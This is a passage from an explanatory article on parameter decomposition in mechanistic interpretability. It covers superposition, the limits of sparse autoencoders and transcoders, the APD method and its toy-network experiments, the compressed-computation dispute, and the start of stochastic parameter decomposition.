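# Parameter decomposition: splitting a neural network's weights, rather than its activations, to get past superposition

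## Superposition, activation dictionaries and the proposal to split the weights

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for splitting a trained neural network into parts simple enough to study one at a time. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a network arrives at its outputs. Most work in that branch studies the signals that pass through a network. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's weights, the numbers learned in training, into many parts that add up to the original weights. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the first version in January 2025, and several of them have since continued the work at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

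### Weights, activations and superposition

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a grid of numbers called a weight matrix, then usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The numbers in the grids are the weights, or parameters, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The numbers that travel between layers are the activations, which change with the input. A forward pass is a single run from input to output, and a neuron is one position in a layer's list of activations. Most large language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information between tokens (words or pieces of words) through several parallel "heads", and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately.

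Neural networks are hard to interpret partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network can represent or compute more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting the features overlap. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network tracks, such as whether a sentence is in German.

Suppose a network uses two neurons to represent three features, A, B and C. It gives each feature a direction in the plane of the two neurons, with (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C, so the directions are 120 degrees apart. When only A is present, the neurons hold (1, 0). A later layer can check for a feature by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching entry of that feature's direction and adding the results (the dot product). This gives 1 for A and −0.5 for each of B and C, and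 a ReLU then sets the two negative results to zero, leaving only A. If all three features are present at once, their directions cancel and both neurons hold zero, so the later layer can't detect any of them. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. It also makes individual neurons hard to interpret, since the first neuron, for example, goes up for A and down for both B and C.

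This is why many researchers expect superposition to make networks hard to explain. The neurons, heads and layers that engineers built are apparently not the units of the computation, and nobody knows beforehand how many units there are. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), which began the work on parameter decomposition, notes that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long, and that each neuron does several jobs. However, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges an argument from the research group Transluce that descriptions in terms of neurons are less wasteful than people had thought.

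### Activation dictionaries

The standard remedy is to give up on single neurons and look for the arrows. An activation dictionary is a learned set of directions, only a few of them active at a time, that together describe a network's activations. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. *Methodological disaster zone* describes its job as disentangling features that may overlap in the activations, so that each gets a dimension of its own. An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a much longer list $h$, most of whose entries are zero. It then tries to rebuild $x$ as a weighted sum of directions $d_i$, one for each entry of $h$:

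$$\hat{x} = \sum_i h_i d_i, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|$$

Each entry, together with its direction, is called a latent. The first term of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes having many latents active, with $\lambda$ setting the trade-off between them. A common variant called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest entries. Given enough examples from the two-neuron network above, an SAE with three latents should find the arrows for A, B and C.

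A transcoder works the same way but has a different target. It reads the input of a layer, typically an MLP, and predicts that layer's output, so the loss compares $\sum_i h_i d_i$ with $\text{MLP}(x)$. Each latent therefore links a condition on the layer's input to a contribution to its output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads at one layer but has a separate output direction for each of several later layers. Researchers can replace the network's MLP layers with such transcoders to get a replacement model, then draw an attribution graph, which shows how latents influenced one another in producing a particular output.

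Bushnaq and colleagues, whose own method competes with transcoders and their relatives, credit these tools with significant advances in understanding the representations inside networks. They describe work on cross-layer transcoders as the closest counterpart to their own circuit analysis. That work had already produced attribution graphs for language models, which Kamath and colleagues had extended to attention layers. Critics dispute whether the latents are the units in which the network computes. The method builds in some assumptions about those units. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq names two that people in the field often make: that a feature is a single number, and that one can read it off the activations by projecting them onto one fixed direction.

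### The case against dictionaries

Braun and colleagues open their paper with a list of complaints and refer readers to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) for more. That review has contributors from Apollo, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The complaint with the most direct evidence is that dictionaries do not settle on one set of units. If they did, a large dictionary would contain everything in a smaller one, and its latents would not break down further. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested both points. Some latents from a larger SAE improved a smaller one when added to it, so the smaller one had missed something. Others played the same role as similar latents already there. Leask then trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the directions of the first and found that latents of large dictionaries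 often decompose into combinations of latents from a smaller one.

The features an SAE learns depend on chance as well as on its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same network and the same data, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting point of training. With 131,000 latents on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The pattern held across three language models and two datasets. Older SAEs, which use the sparsity penalty in the formula above, were more stable across seeds than the state-of-the-art TopK kind.

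Neither paper tells researchers to abandon dictionaries. Leask suggests choosing a size to suit the task, and Paulo and Belrose call the result a "pragmatically useful decomposition". *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, June 2026) offers a stronger defence. It estimates, for each latent, the probability that a similar one would reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents accounted for most of what matters for reconstructing activations and for the network's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare surface patterns in the text. In a synthetic model whose true features were known, some of the unstable latents reflected a real low-dimensional space that each training run had divided differently. These results considerably weaken the objection based on the 30% figure, because the features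 that fail to recur are mostly the ones that matter least. The objection still applies to those features, because even when the space is reproducible, the individual latents that a researcher would label and connect into a circuit are not.

Feature splitting is a related problem. As a dictionary grows, one general latent tends to break into many narrow ones, and the training objective doesn't determine when to stop. Braun and colleagues explain why with a thought experiment about a layer that only applies a linear map, a single matrix multiplication in $d$ dimensions. A transcoder trained on that layer can always lower its loss by learning more latents, each for a narrower slice of the inputs, even though the layer's computation is simple. Splitting makes circuits harder to trace. Two neighbouring layers with 1,000 latents each have a million possible connections between them, and making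 both dictionaries ten times larger raises that to a hundred million, with nothing in the training to keep the number of connections low.

Activation dictionaries also fail to reproduce part of the activations. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier result in which replacing one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents reduced the model's performance to that of a model trained with about 10% of the compute. A transcoder approximates a layer with sums of simple functions, but the layer's own nonlinearity may have quite a different shape, so Braun and colleagues expect some error to remain for any finite dictionary, however large.

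The sparsity term may also reward the wrong answer, even when reconstruction is perfect. The essay *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, also written at Apollo Research, gives an example with four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Suppose later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents can learn one for each object, so that one latent is active at a time, or one each for blue, red, square and circle, so that two are active. The SAE will learn the first option because it is sparser, although the network doesn't use "blue square" as a unit. With only four objects, colour and shape can still be recovered by regrouping the latents, but in a real layer nobody would know how to regroup them without looking at what the later layers do.

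The essay makes the same point more generally by distinguishing features of the activations from features of the model. Suppose a network's two inputs always lie on some complicated curve in the training data, but the network never uses that fact. Anyone who studies the activations will find the curve and may well think it important. The activations can also fail to reveal something the model does use. Ten neurons may work together to approximate $x^2$, with only one direction among the ten affecting anything downstream, and nothing in the activations identifies that direction. Transcoders, which use a layer's input and output together, avoid some of these problems, and the essay mentions them among the better approaches. It also says that probably no public technique, in its standard version, handles all of the essay's counterexamples.

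Dictionaries also don't explain why some of their latents point in similar directions. Braun and colleagues cite earlier work on meta-SAEs in which a latent for Einstein pointed in a direction similar to those of latents related to Germany, physics and famous people. If latents are independent units, this similarity is a coincidence. Braun and colleagues suspect that the Einstein latent points partly in the physics direction because the network applies physics-related computations to activations along that direction.

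The main objection motivating a change of method is that a transcoder is built differently from the layer it replaces, so a finding about its latents does not translate into a statement about any particular weights. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a researcher who wants to change one behaviour therefore does not know which weights to edit, and that it is hard to predict how the network will act on data unlike the data used to train the dictionary. Dictionaries that suit MLPs are also hard to adapt to attention layers.

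### Looking for mechanisms in the weights

Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* says that researchers understand the information flowing through networks better than the machinery that processes it. Parameter decomposition studies that machinery directly. Training changes only the weights, so whatever procedures a network has learned must be in them. Braun and colleagues treat all of a network's weights as one long vector, a single point in "parameter space", and look for mechanisms as vectors in the same space, which they call parameter components. The full vector does everything the network does, the zero vector does nothing, and the mechanisms are somewhere in between. Because a parameter component has an entry for every weight, it can span many neurons and several layers, unlike a neuron or an attention head.

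In the proposal's example, a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may be spread across several layers, but together they form one vector. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on inputs that call for the fact. On all other inputs, removing the vector should make no difference. Removing or shrinking a part to see what happens is called ablation, and it is the basic test in all of this work.

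This also gives a way to define "feature", which has never had an agreed meaning. Braun and colleagues propose that a feature is a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat" would then be a feature, but "cat or car" would be one only if the network had a mechanism dedicated to the pair.

The simplest piece of a weight matrix is a matrix of rank one. It has one direction that it reads from and one that it writes to, and one obtains it by multiplying every entry of the second by every entry of the first. Reading from (1, 2) and writing to (3, 1) gives

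$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input (1, 1) gives a reading of 1 + 2 = 3, so the output is (9, 3), three times the writing direction (3, 1). The input (2, −1) gives a reading of 2 − 2 = 0, so the output is zero. Every output is a multiple of (3, 1). The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of such pieces that add up to it.

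Nothing forbids using more pieces than the rank, and superposition calls for exactly that. The matrix that writes features A, B and C into the two neurons of the earlier example has the three arrows as its columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.87 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.87 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix}$$

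The matrix has rank two, but it splits naturally into three rank-one pieces, one for each feature. When only feature A is present, the other two pieces output zero and can be removed. Singular value decomposition, the textbook way to factor a matrix, gives only two pieces here, and each mixes features. Later versions of the method split each matrix into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, and then group them into full components.

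### What makes a split a good one

A matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so Braun and colleagues set three criteria for the components. The components must add up to the original weights, a requirement Bushnaq and colleagues later named parameter-faithfulness. Each input should need as few components as possible (minimality), and each component should contain as little computation as possible (simplicity). Without the simplicity criterion, treating the whole network as a single component would satisfy the other two.

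Parameter-faithfulness is a stricter requirement than matching behaviour, because networks with different weights can behave identically. It has also been proposed as a way to prevent feature splitting. In the thought experiment with the linear map, a transcoder can keep adding latents indefinitely, but the number of weight components is limited because they must sum to the original matrix. Braun and colleagues argue that the best solution is one component that performs the whole map. Bushnaq and colleagues later compared the two approaches on a small language model and found less splitting among the weight components.

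Requiring the components to sum to the network's weights does not ensure that they explain the network. The essay *Mech interp is not pre paradigmatic* claims that this requirement leaves no mechanism missing, but a commenter asked what happens if one extracts some components one can explain and is left with a large one that one cannot. Braun and colleagues describe a worse case, in which all the components but the last have nothing to do with the network's workings, and the last is whatever makes the total correct. To rule this out, they add a stricter condition, which later papers call mechanistic faithfulness. It requires that one can remove the unneeded components, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.

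Minimality and simplicity both come from one older idea, the minimum description length principle, according to which the best account of some data is the shortest. Here the thing to describe is the set of mechanisms at work on a given input. Suppose there are $C$ components in all. Naming one of them takes $\log_2 C$ bits. Recording how strongly it acts takes another $\alpha$ bits for each rank-one piece inside it, so that a component of rank $r_c$, counted over all the matrices it touches, costs $\alpha r_c$. The description length for an input $x$ is then

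$$L(x) = \sum_{c \text{ active on } x} \left( \log_2 C + \alpha\, r_c \right)$$

The first term grows with the number of active components and the second with their complexity. For example, with 1,024 components and $\alpha = 8$, two separate rank-one components take 18 bits each to describe, or 36 when both are active. Merged into one rank-two component, they take 26, because only one component has to be identified. When only one of the two is needed, the merged component still takes 26 bits, compared with 18 for the separate one. Merging therefore shortens the description on average if the two act together on more than about 44% of the inputs that use either. The choice of $\alpha$ controls how fine the decomposition is. When $\alpha$ is zero, everything merges back into the original network, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, every component shrinks to rank one.

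The derivation has weaknesses. When Apollo Research announced the method, a reader asked why a component of rank two should need two numbers to record its strength, when one is enough to indicate whether to switch it on. The reply conceded that this part of the mathematics was still unsatisfying. Bushnaq and colleagues raise a deeper difficulty. These methods minimise the length of a description of the weights in use, which is only a stand-in for the length of a description of the computation those weights perform. They say that they have no principled measure of how simple a component's computation is.

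The criteria rest on the assumption that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues say they take this for granted, because without it a network would not be modular and no method could divide it into working parts. In support, they point out that a piece of a weight matrix does nothing when the activations have no component along its reading direction, as with (2, −1) above, and that nothing passes through a ReLU neuron whose input is negative. This shows that some weights can be inactive on a given input, but not that the active and inactive parts form distinct mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues add in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist at all outside toy networks. Braun and colleagues also need to assume that the mechanisms add together in parameter space, which is approximately true in theoretical constructions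 of computation in superposition.

Some readers have wondered how much difference it makes to decompose weights rather than activations. In the comments on *Mech interp is not pre paradigmatic*, Adam Shai replaced "parameter" with "activation" in a passage praising parameter decomposition and found that it read about as well. Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote both decomposition papers, agreed that the approach keeps most of the older ideas, since he and his colleagues designed it to fix their failures, but he expected it to clear up confusion about terms such as "feature" and "circuit". A commenter on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argued that someone who knows every weight of a classifier that separates A from B still can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are. That information comes from the inputs, and parameter decomposition needs it too. In practice, researchers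 label a weight component much as they label a latent, by looking at the text on which it becomes active.

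## Attribution-based decomposition on three toy networks

Braun and colleagues turned faithfulness, minimality and simplicity into a training procedure called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They tested it on networks small enough that they believed they knew the correct decomposition in advance. APD mostly found the expected pieces, but one network later turned out to work differently than they had thought.

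### How the method works

APD starts from a trained network, the target model, whose weights $\theta^*$ stay fixed throughout. The procedure trains a set of $C$ parameter components $P_1, \dots, P_C$, each the size of the whole network. Training minimises a sum of three losses, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set by hand:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}$$

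The faithfulness loss penalises any gap between the target's weights and the sum of the components:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \Big\lVert \theta^* - \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c \Big\rVert^2$$

Without it, the components could form a different network that only behaves like the target, which is the main objection to transcoders.

The minimality loss needs an estimate of which components matter for a given input. The direct way to get one would be to remove components in every possible combination and rerun the network each time. For 130 components, the number Braun and colleagues used on one of their toys, that means about $10^{39}$ runs. APD uses gradients instead. It runs the target model once and then works backwards from each output to find how fast that output would change if each weight changed slightly. Multiplying these rates by the entries of a component and adding up the results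 gives an estimate of what removing the component would do. The attribution of component $c$ on input $x$ combines these estimates over the network's $d$ outputs $f_1, \dots, f_d$:

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d} \sum_{o=1}^{d} \big( \nabla_\theta f_o(x, \theta^*) \cdot P_c \big)^2}$$

A network with two weights that computes $3x_1 + 5x_2$ can be split into the components (3, 0) and (0, 5). On the input (1, 0), the output changes at rate 1 with the first weight and doesn't change with the second. The attributions are therefore 3 and 0, and removing the second component would indeed leave this output unchanged.

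APD then selects the components with the largest attributions. It does this for a whole batch of inputs at once, using a technique from sparse autoencoders known as batch top-k. With $k = 0.211$ and a batch of 2,048 inputs, for example, it keeps the 432 largest attributions anywhere in the batch. An input with two features can then use two components, and an input with none can use none. For each input, APD adds up the selected components and runs the network a second time with only that sum as its weights. The loss compares the two outputs:

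$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}(x) = D\Big( f(x, \theta^*),\; f\big(x, \textstyle\sum_c s_c(x) P_c\big) \Big)$$

Here $s_c(x)$ is 1 for a selected component and 0 for the rest, and $D$ is a measure of distance such as the mean squared error. The loss trains the few selected components to reproduce the network's output on that input on their own. Without this loss, nothing would connect the components to particular inputs, and any factorisation of the weight matrices into simple pieces would satisfy the other losses.

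The selected components might still compute the right output differently from the target network. On two of the toy networks, Braun and colleagues therefore also trained the second run to reproduce the target's activations after each ReLU. They leave open how strictly to require this match. Theories of computation in superposition predict that unused components add a little noise to a layer, which its nonlinearity then filters out, so requiring an exact match everywhere would be a mistake.

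The simplicity loss discourages a component from absorbing several mechanisms, or the whole network. Ideally it would count the rank of each active component, but rank only takes whole values, so gradient-based training can't lower it gradually. APD uses singular values as a stand-in. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into rank-one pieces at right angles to one another, and each singular value is the strength of one piece. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. Writing $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ for the $m$-th singular value of component $c$ in weight matrix $l$, the loss is

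$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}(x) = \sum_{c} s_c(x) \sum_{l,m} \lambda_{c,l,m}^{\,p}$$

The inner sum is a power of the Schatten $p$-norm. Braun and colleagues set $p$ to 0.9 or 1. At 0.9, a matrix with a single singular value of 1 has a penalty of 1, while a matrix of the same overall size with two singular values of 0.71 has a penalty of about 1.46. Training therefore tends to concentrate a component in few directions. APD stores each component as a sum of rank-one pieces and computes the penalty from their sizes, which avoids a full singular value decomposition at every step. Unlike true rank, the penalty also falls when a component gets smaller.

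None of these losses directly enforces the strict condition that one can remove unneeded components in any combination. Checking this during training would take too much computation, so APD relies on the attributions and on tests after training. APD also keeps the biases, the constants that a layer adds after multiplying, in a separate component that is always on.

### Five features in two dimensions

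The simplest test was a standard toy model of superposition. It squeezes five input features into two hidden dimensions and then tries to restore them:

$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

$W$ has two rows and five columns, one for each feature. Each feature is present in 5% of the inputs. Networks trained on this task often arrange the five columns as a regular pentagon. With columns of length 1, that gives

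$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 \\ 0 & 0.95 & 0.59 & -0.59 & -0.95 \end{pmatrix}$$

If only the first feature is present, with value 1, then $W^\top W x$ is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). The two values of 0.31 are interference from overlapping directions. Adding a bias of −0.31 to every output and then applying the ReLU removes them and leaves (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). A trained network can make up for the lost 0.31 by lengthening the columns of $W$.

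If we keep only the first column of $W$ and set the other four to zero, $W^\top W x$ becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the same bias and ReLU again give (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). The other columns contributed only interference, which the ReLU removed. The natural mechanisms are therefore rank-one matrices, each holding one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere, as in the earlier example with three features.

Singular value decomposition can't find all five, because it again returns at most two pieces. For a perfect pentagon the two singular values are equal, so even those two pieces aren't unique. One valid choice is the top and bottom rows of $W$. The top row mixes all five features and the bottom row mixes four, and an input containing only the second feature needs both rows. The pieces in APD don't have to be at right angles, so APD isn't limited to two.

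APD found five components, one per feature. For each column of $W$, Braun and colleagues found the component whose corresponding column was closest in direction. The cosine similarity between the two columns, which is 1 for identical directions, averaged 0.998. They repeated the test on a larger version with 40 features in ten dimensions, where singular value decomposition could give at most ten pieces, and got 0.996.

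The lengths matched less well, with the components' columns averaging 89% of the correct length in the small network and 94% in the larger one. Since the components add up to $W$, the missing part of each column must be spread over the other components. Braun and colleagues speculate that the minimality and simplicity losses conflict here. Interference makes the target's outputs noisy, and a component can reproduce some of that noise by including small amounts of other features' columns.

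The small network was also difficult to decompose. Training was brittle and worked only when the attributions were computed from the components instead of the target model, a change that didn't help anywhere else. According to the paper, the difficulty came from strong interference among five features in two dimensions. The version with 40 features was easier to decompose.

This result shows that splitting weights can overcome the limit that rank places on ordinary factorisation. It does not show an advantage over activation dictionaries, since an SAE trained on the two hidden dimensions should be able to find the same five directions. The directions can also be read directly from the matrix, because each input is a single feature with its own column.

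### More functions than neurons

Braun and colleagues designed a harder test, in which a network seems to compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. The network receives 100 inputs and must return $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each one. Each input is present with a probability of 1% and, when present, takes a value between −1 and 1. The network has only 50 neurons to compute the 100 ReLUs.

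A fixed random matrix $W_E$ first assigns each input its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. The MLP layer reads from this space and adds its result to what is already there (a residual connection). The transpose of $W_E$ then maps the sum to 100 outputs. The residual connection supplies the $x_i$ part of the answer, so the MLP should only have to supply $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$.

The obvious solution uses one neuron for each of 50 functions and leaves out the other 50. The mean squared error for an omitted function is 1/6 when its input is present, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network's error is lower, about 0.06, and it handles all 100 inputs about equally well. When one input is 1, the correct output is 2 and the network gives about 1.6. Several neurons contribute to each function, and each neuron contributes to several functions.

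Braun and colleagues decomposed only the MLP's weights. They started with 130 components because some tend to "die" during training, after which no input activates them. To compare the result with the target, they calculated how much each neuron contributes to each function by multiplying the strength of its connection from the function's input by the strength of its connection to the matching output. For each of the 100 functions, they found a component that uses the same neurons in similar proportions, though somewhat more weakly. The match should not be perfect, because the target's figures include interference from overlapping functions, which a clean component should leave out.

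They then tested whether components that looked irrelevant to an input really were, by removing a random half of the components in each run. The output changed only slightly if they kept the components responsible for the inputs that were present, but the error rose a great deal if they removed them. This test comes close to the strict condition that irrelevant components can be removed in any combination, and it is better evidence than the visual match between neurons. However, the errors fell into two clusters instead of one, because some components also carried part of a second function, and removing them did harm whenever the input for that function was present.

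The number $k$ caused much of this mixing. On average, one input is active at a time, but some batches exceed that average. If $k$ is 1, APD has too few components for those batches and puts two functions into one component. Braun and colleagues set $k$ to 1.28 so that this would almost never happen. Most batches then had more components than they needed, and APD divided some functions among several of them. When a later test allowed only one component per input, a noticeable share of the functions were computed poorly. Setting $k$ to 1 reduced that problem but produced more components that held two complete functions.

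A two-layer version tested whether a component could span layers. It had the same 100 inputs but divided the 50 neurons between two MLP layers of 25. Starting with 200 components, APD again found components that matched the individual functions and used neurons from both layers. An ordinary transcoder can't do this directly because it covers one layer at a time. APD made more errors than with a single layer, and more components held two functions. Restricting each component to rank one in each matrix mostly solved both this problem and the splitting, since a rank-one component can't hold two functions.

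In an appendix, Braun and colleagues also describe a network that they wrote by hand, so its mechanisms were known. It adds up four wavy curves, each switched on by its own control input and computed by its own ten neurons. APD separated the weights for the four curves only approximately. Some components contained weights that do not exist in the target network, and a few weights ended up in the wrong component. Small changes in the training settings led to very different results, and they call the decomposition they show "cherry-picked". They suspect that APD copes less well with hand-written networks than with trained ones. The result is still awkward for APD, because the correct decomposition is least open to argument in this network.

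### The dispute over compressed computation

Braun and colleagues called the behaviour of the 50-neuron network "compressed computation" because they weren't sure it was computation in superposition, which should work only when few inputs are present at once. Their network didn't seem to depend on that condition as much as expected. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues concluded in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) that the network gets its advantage in another way. They first made the argument in a 2025 post with the same title. One of them, Stefan Heimersheim, had also worked on APD.

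Their explanation starts with the residual connection. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly at right angles, but not exactly. The typical overlap between two of them is about 0.03, so a little of every input leaks into every other output. To produce the correct answer, the MLP has to supply the ReLUs and also cancel this leakage. Its real task is

$$\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E W_E^\top$$

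where $I$ is the identity matrix and $M$, the "mixing matrix", describes the leakage to be cancelled. One would expect the extra term to make the task harder. In fact it gives the network a way to lower its error without computing any more ReLUs.

Bhagat and colleagues removed the residual connection and trained an MLP directly on this formula, which let them vary $M$. With $M$ set to zero, the trained network no longer beat the obvious solution that ignores half the functions. As they increased $M$ from zero, the error fell almost linearly, then rose again at large values. A random $M$ unrelated to any embedding gave a similar result.

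Bhagat and colleagues tested Braun and colleagues' assumption that the residual connection was needed only to help the network learn. They trained a network with the mixing term, then continued training without it. The error immediately jumped to the level of the obvious solution or above. If the network had learned a clever way to compute 100 ReLUs, it should have kept at least some of its advantage.

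The weights add to the strong evidence that the trained network depends on the mixing matrix $M$. The directions that its 50 neurons read from and write to lie mostly in the 50-dimensional space spanned by the eigenvectors that $M$ scales without reversing (those with positive eigenvalues). The post also describes an untrained network whose weights come from factorising $M$ plus the identity. This network also beats the obvious solution for some sizes of $M$, but it doesn't do as well as the trained one, and Bhagat and colleagues say they haven't fully worked out how the trained network operates.

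The loss function was part of the reason. A commenter on the post suggested that superposition would need a loss that penalises large errors more heavily than mean squared error does. Superposition computes every function slightly wrong, while the obvious solution computes half of them perfectly and the others not at all. For example, if one solution has an error of 1 on one function and 0 on another, and a second solution has an error of 0.7 on both, their squared errors add up to 1 and 0.98, which are nearly equal. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.48, so a loss based on them is much lower when the error is spread out.

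In a July 2026 post written with a collaborator, Linda examined a simpler case in which a network stores features in a few neurons and reads them out linearly. One example has three features, two neurons, and exactly one feature present at a time. If two features get a neuron each and the third is ignored, the squared error is 1 a third of the time, which averages to 1/3. Arranging all three features at 120 degrees to each other, with the best scale for the readout, produces the same average, so mean squared error gives no reason to prefer superposition. Linda relies on worked cases and approximations and doesn't prove this in general. The result also doesn't count against the test on the five-feature network above, because that network has a ReLU after its readout, which removes small interference.

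Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, made the suggested change. They dropped the residual connection, kept 100 inputs and 50 neurons, and trained on the fourth power of the error. The network learned all 100 functions about equally well. A network that computes half of the functions and ignores the others has about 28 times its fourth-power error. When trained on the squared error, the same architecture again learned only half of the functions. Every exponent they tried above 2 produced the more even solution.

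Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out most of how the new network operates. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron responds to ten to twelve inputs. Since any two sets overlap only a little, the pattern of active neurons identifies the input. When they moved one input's activation values onto another input's neurons, the network's strongest output was always the one for the second input. A network built from these sets and three adjustable numbers had an error only 13% higher than the trained network's. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), a separate paper on codes of this kind, accepts that this network computes in superposition and describes the original as mostly exploiting the mixing term.

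APD's success at untangling weights still holds despite the dispute. The original network did spread its handling of each input over several shared neurons, and APD did separate the overlapping weights into pieces that could mostly be removed without affecting other inputs. But the experiment no longer shows that APD can handle a network that computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. The same doubt probably applies to the two-layer version, which uses the same kind of random embedding, although Bhagat and colleagues analysed only the single-layer network.

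The dispute also weakens the claim that APD recovered "ground truth". Braun and colleagues assumed that the network computed the 100 functions in its training task one by one, and they treated those functions as the correct pieces. Nobody had established how the network worked, and APD's results did not show that cancelling leakage was a large part of its mechanism. The network trained on the fourth power would be a better test, because its mechanism is largely known. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim planned to try APD and its successor on that network but had not done so when they published.

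### Why APD stayed with toys

Braun and colleagues say APD is suitable only for toy models because it requires a lot of computation and is sensitive to its settings. Each component has as many weights as the whole network. The MLP in the single-layer network has 100,000 weights, so its 130 components contain about 13 million numbers. For a network with a billion weights, 10,000 components would contain ten trillion numbers. Larger networks presumably also contain more mechanisms, so in the worst case the memory required grows with the square of the network's size. Braun and colleagues argue that dictionaries for every layer of a large model would also require a lot of computing resources, and that nobody knows in advance how large they need to be.

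The settings that mattered most were the weights on the losses and, to a lesser extent, $k$. The values of $k$ that worked don't follow any simple rule, even in networks where the average number of active features is known exactly:

| Network | Features | Hidden dimensions or neurons | Average number of features present | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small superposition toy | 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.211 |
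| Larger superposition toy | 40 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Compressed computation, one layer | 100 | 50 | 1 | 1.28 |
| Compressed computation, two layers | 100 | 25 + 25 | 1 | 1.28 |

Nobody knows how many mechanisms a language model needs for an average piece of text, so there would be no obvious number to start with. A wrong choice also changes which functions end up together in a component, as the compressed-computation experiments showed, and without a known answer a researcher could easily mistake a merged pair for a single mechanism.

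Gradient attributions are another weak point, because a gradient describes only the effect of a small change. Attention layers use a function called softmax to turn scores into shares that add up to one. If one of two tokens has a score of 10 and the other a score of 0, the first gets more than 99.99% of the attention. Changing its score slightly makes almost no difference, so the gradient estimates that removing the whole score would change the token's share by only about 0.0005. Removing it would in fact cut the share to one half. APD could therefore rank a component as unimportant because it makes the score so large. None of the toy networks contains an attention layer, so these experiments didn't expose the problem.

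The simplicity loss adds up singular values matrix by matrix, so a mechanism spread over two layers can have a higher loss than an equivalent one in a single layer. APD may therefore be biased against the cross-layer mechanisms it was partly designed to find. Braun and colleagues suggested using low-rank components to save memory and replacing the gradient attributions with trained masks, and the next version of the method adopted both.

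## Stochastic decomposition on the same toys and on slightly larger ones

With APD, Braun and colleagues removed random sets of components only after training, to check the result. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) made random removal part of the training. The new method, SPD, uses far less memory than APD. It came closer to the expected components on the same toy networks and also worked on some networks where APD had failed. On the 50-neuron network, however, the two methods split half of the weights differently.

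### Smaller pieces and a learned measure of importance

SPD splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents. Each one is the product of a direction it writes to, $U_c$, and a direction it reads from, $V_c$:

$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c^l \, (V_c^l)^\top$$

Here $l$ labels the matrix, and $C$ can be larger than the matrix's rank, as superposition requires. Rank-one pieces take much less memory than APD's components, which contained about 13 million numbers for the 50-neuron network. Each of the MLP's two matrices measures 1,000 by 50, so a rank-one piece takes only 1,050 numbers. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey started with 100 pieces for each matrix, or 210,000 numbers in total. Since every piece already has rank one, SPD needs no simplicity loss. But a mechanism that has a higher rank or spans several matrices now consists of several subcomponents, which somebody has to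 group afterwards.

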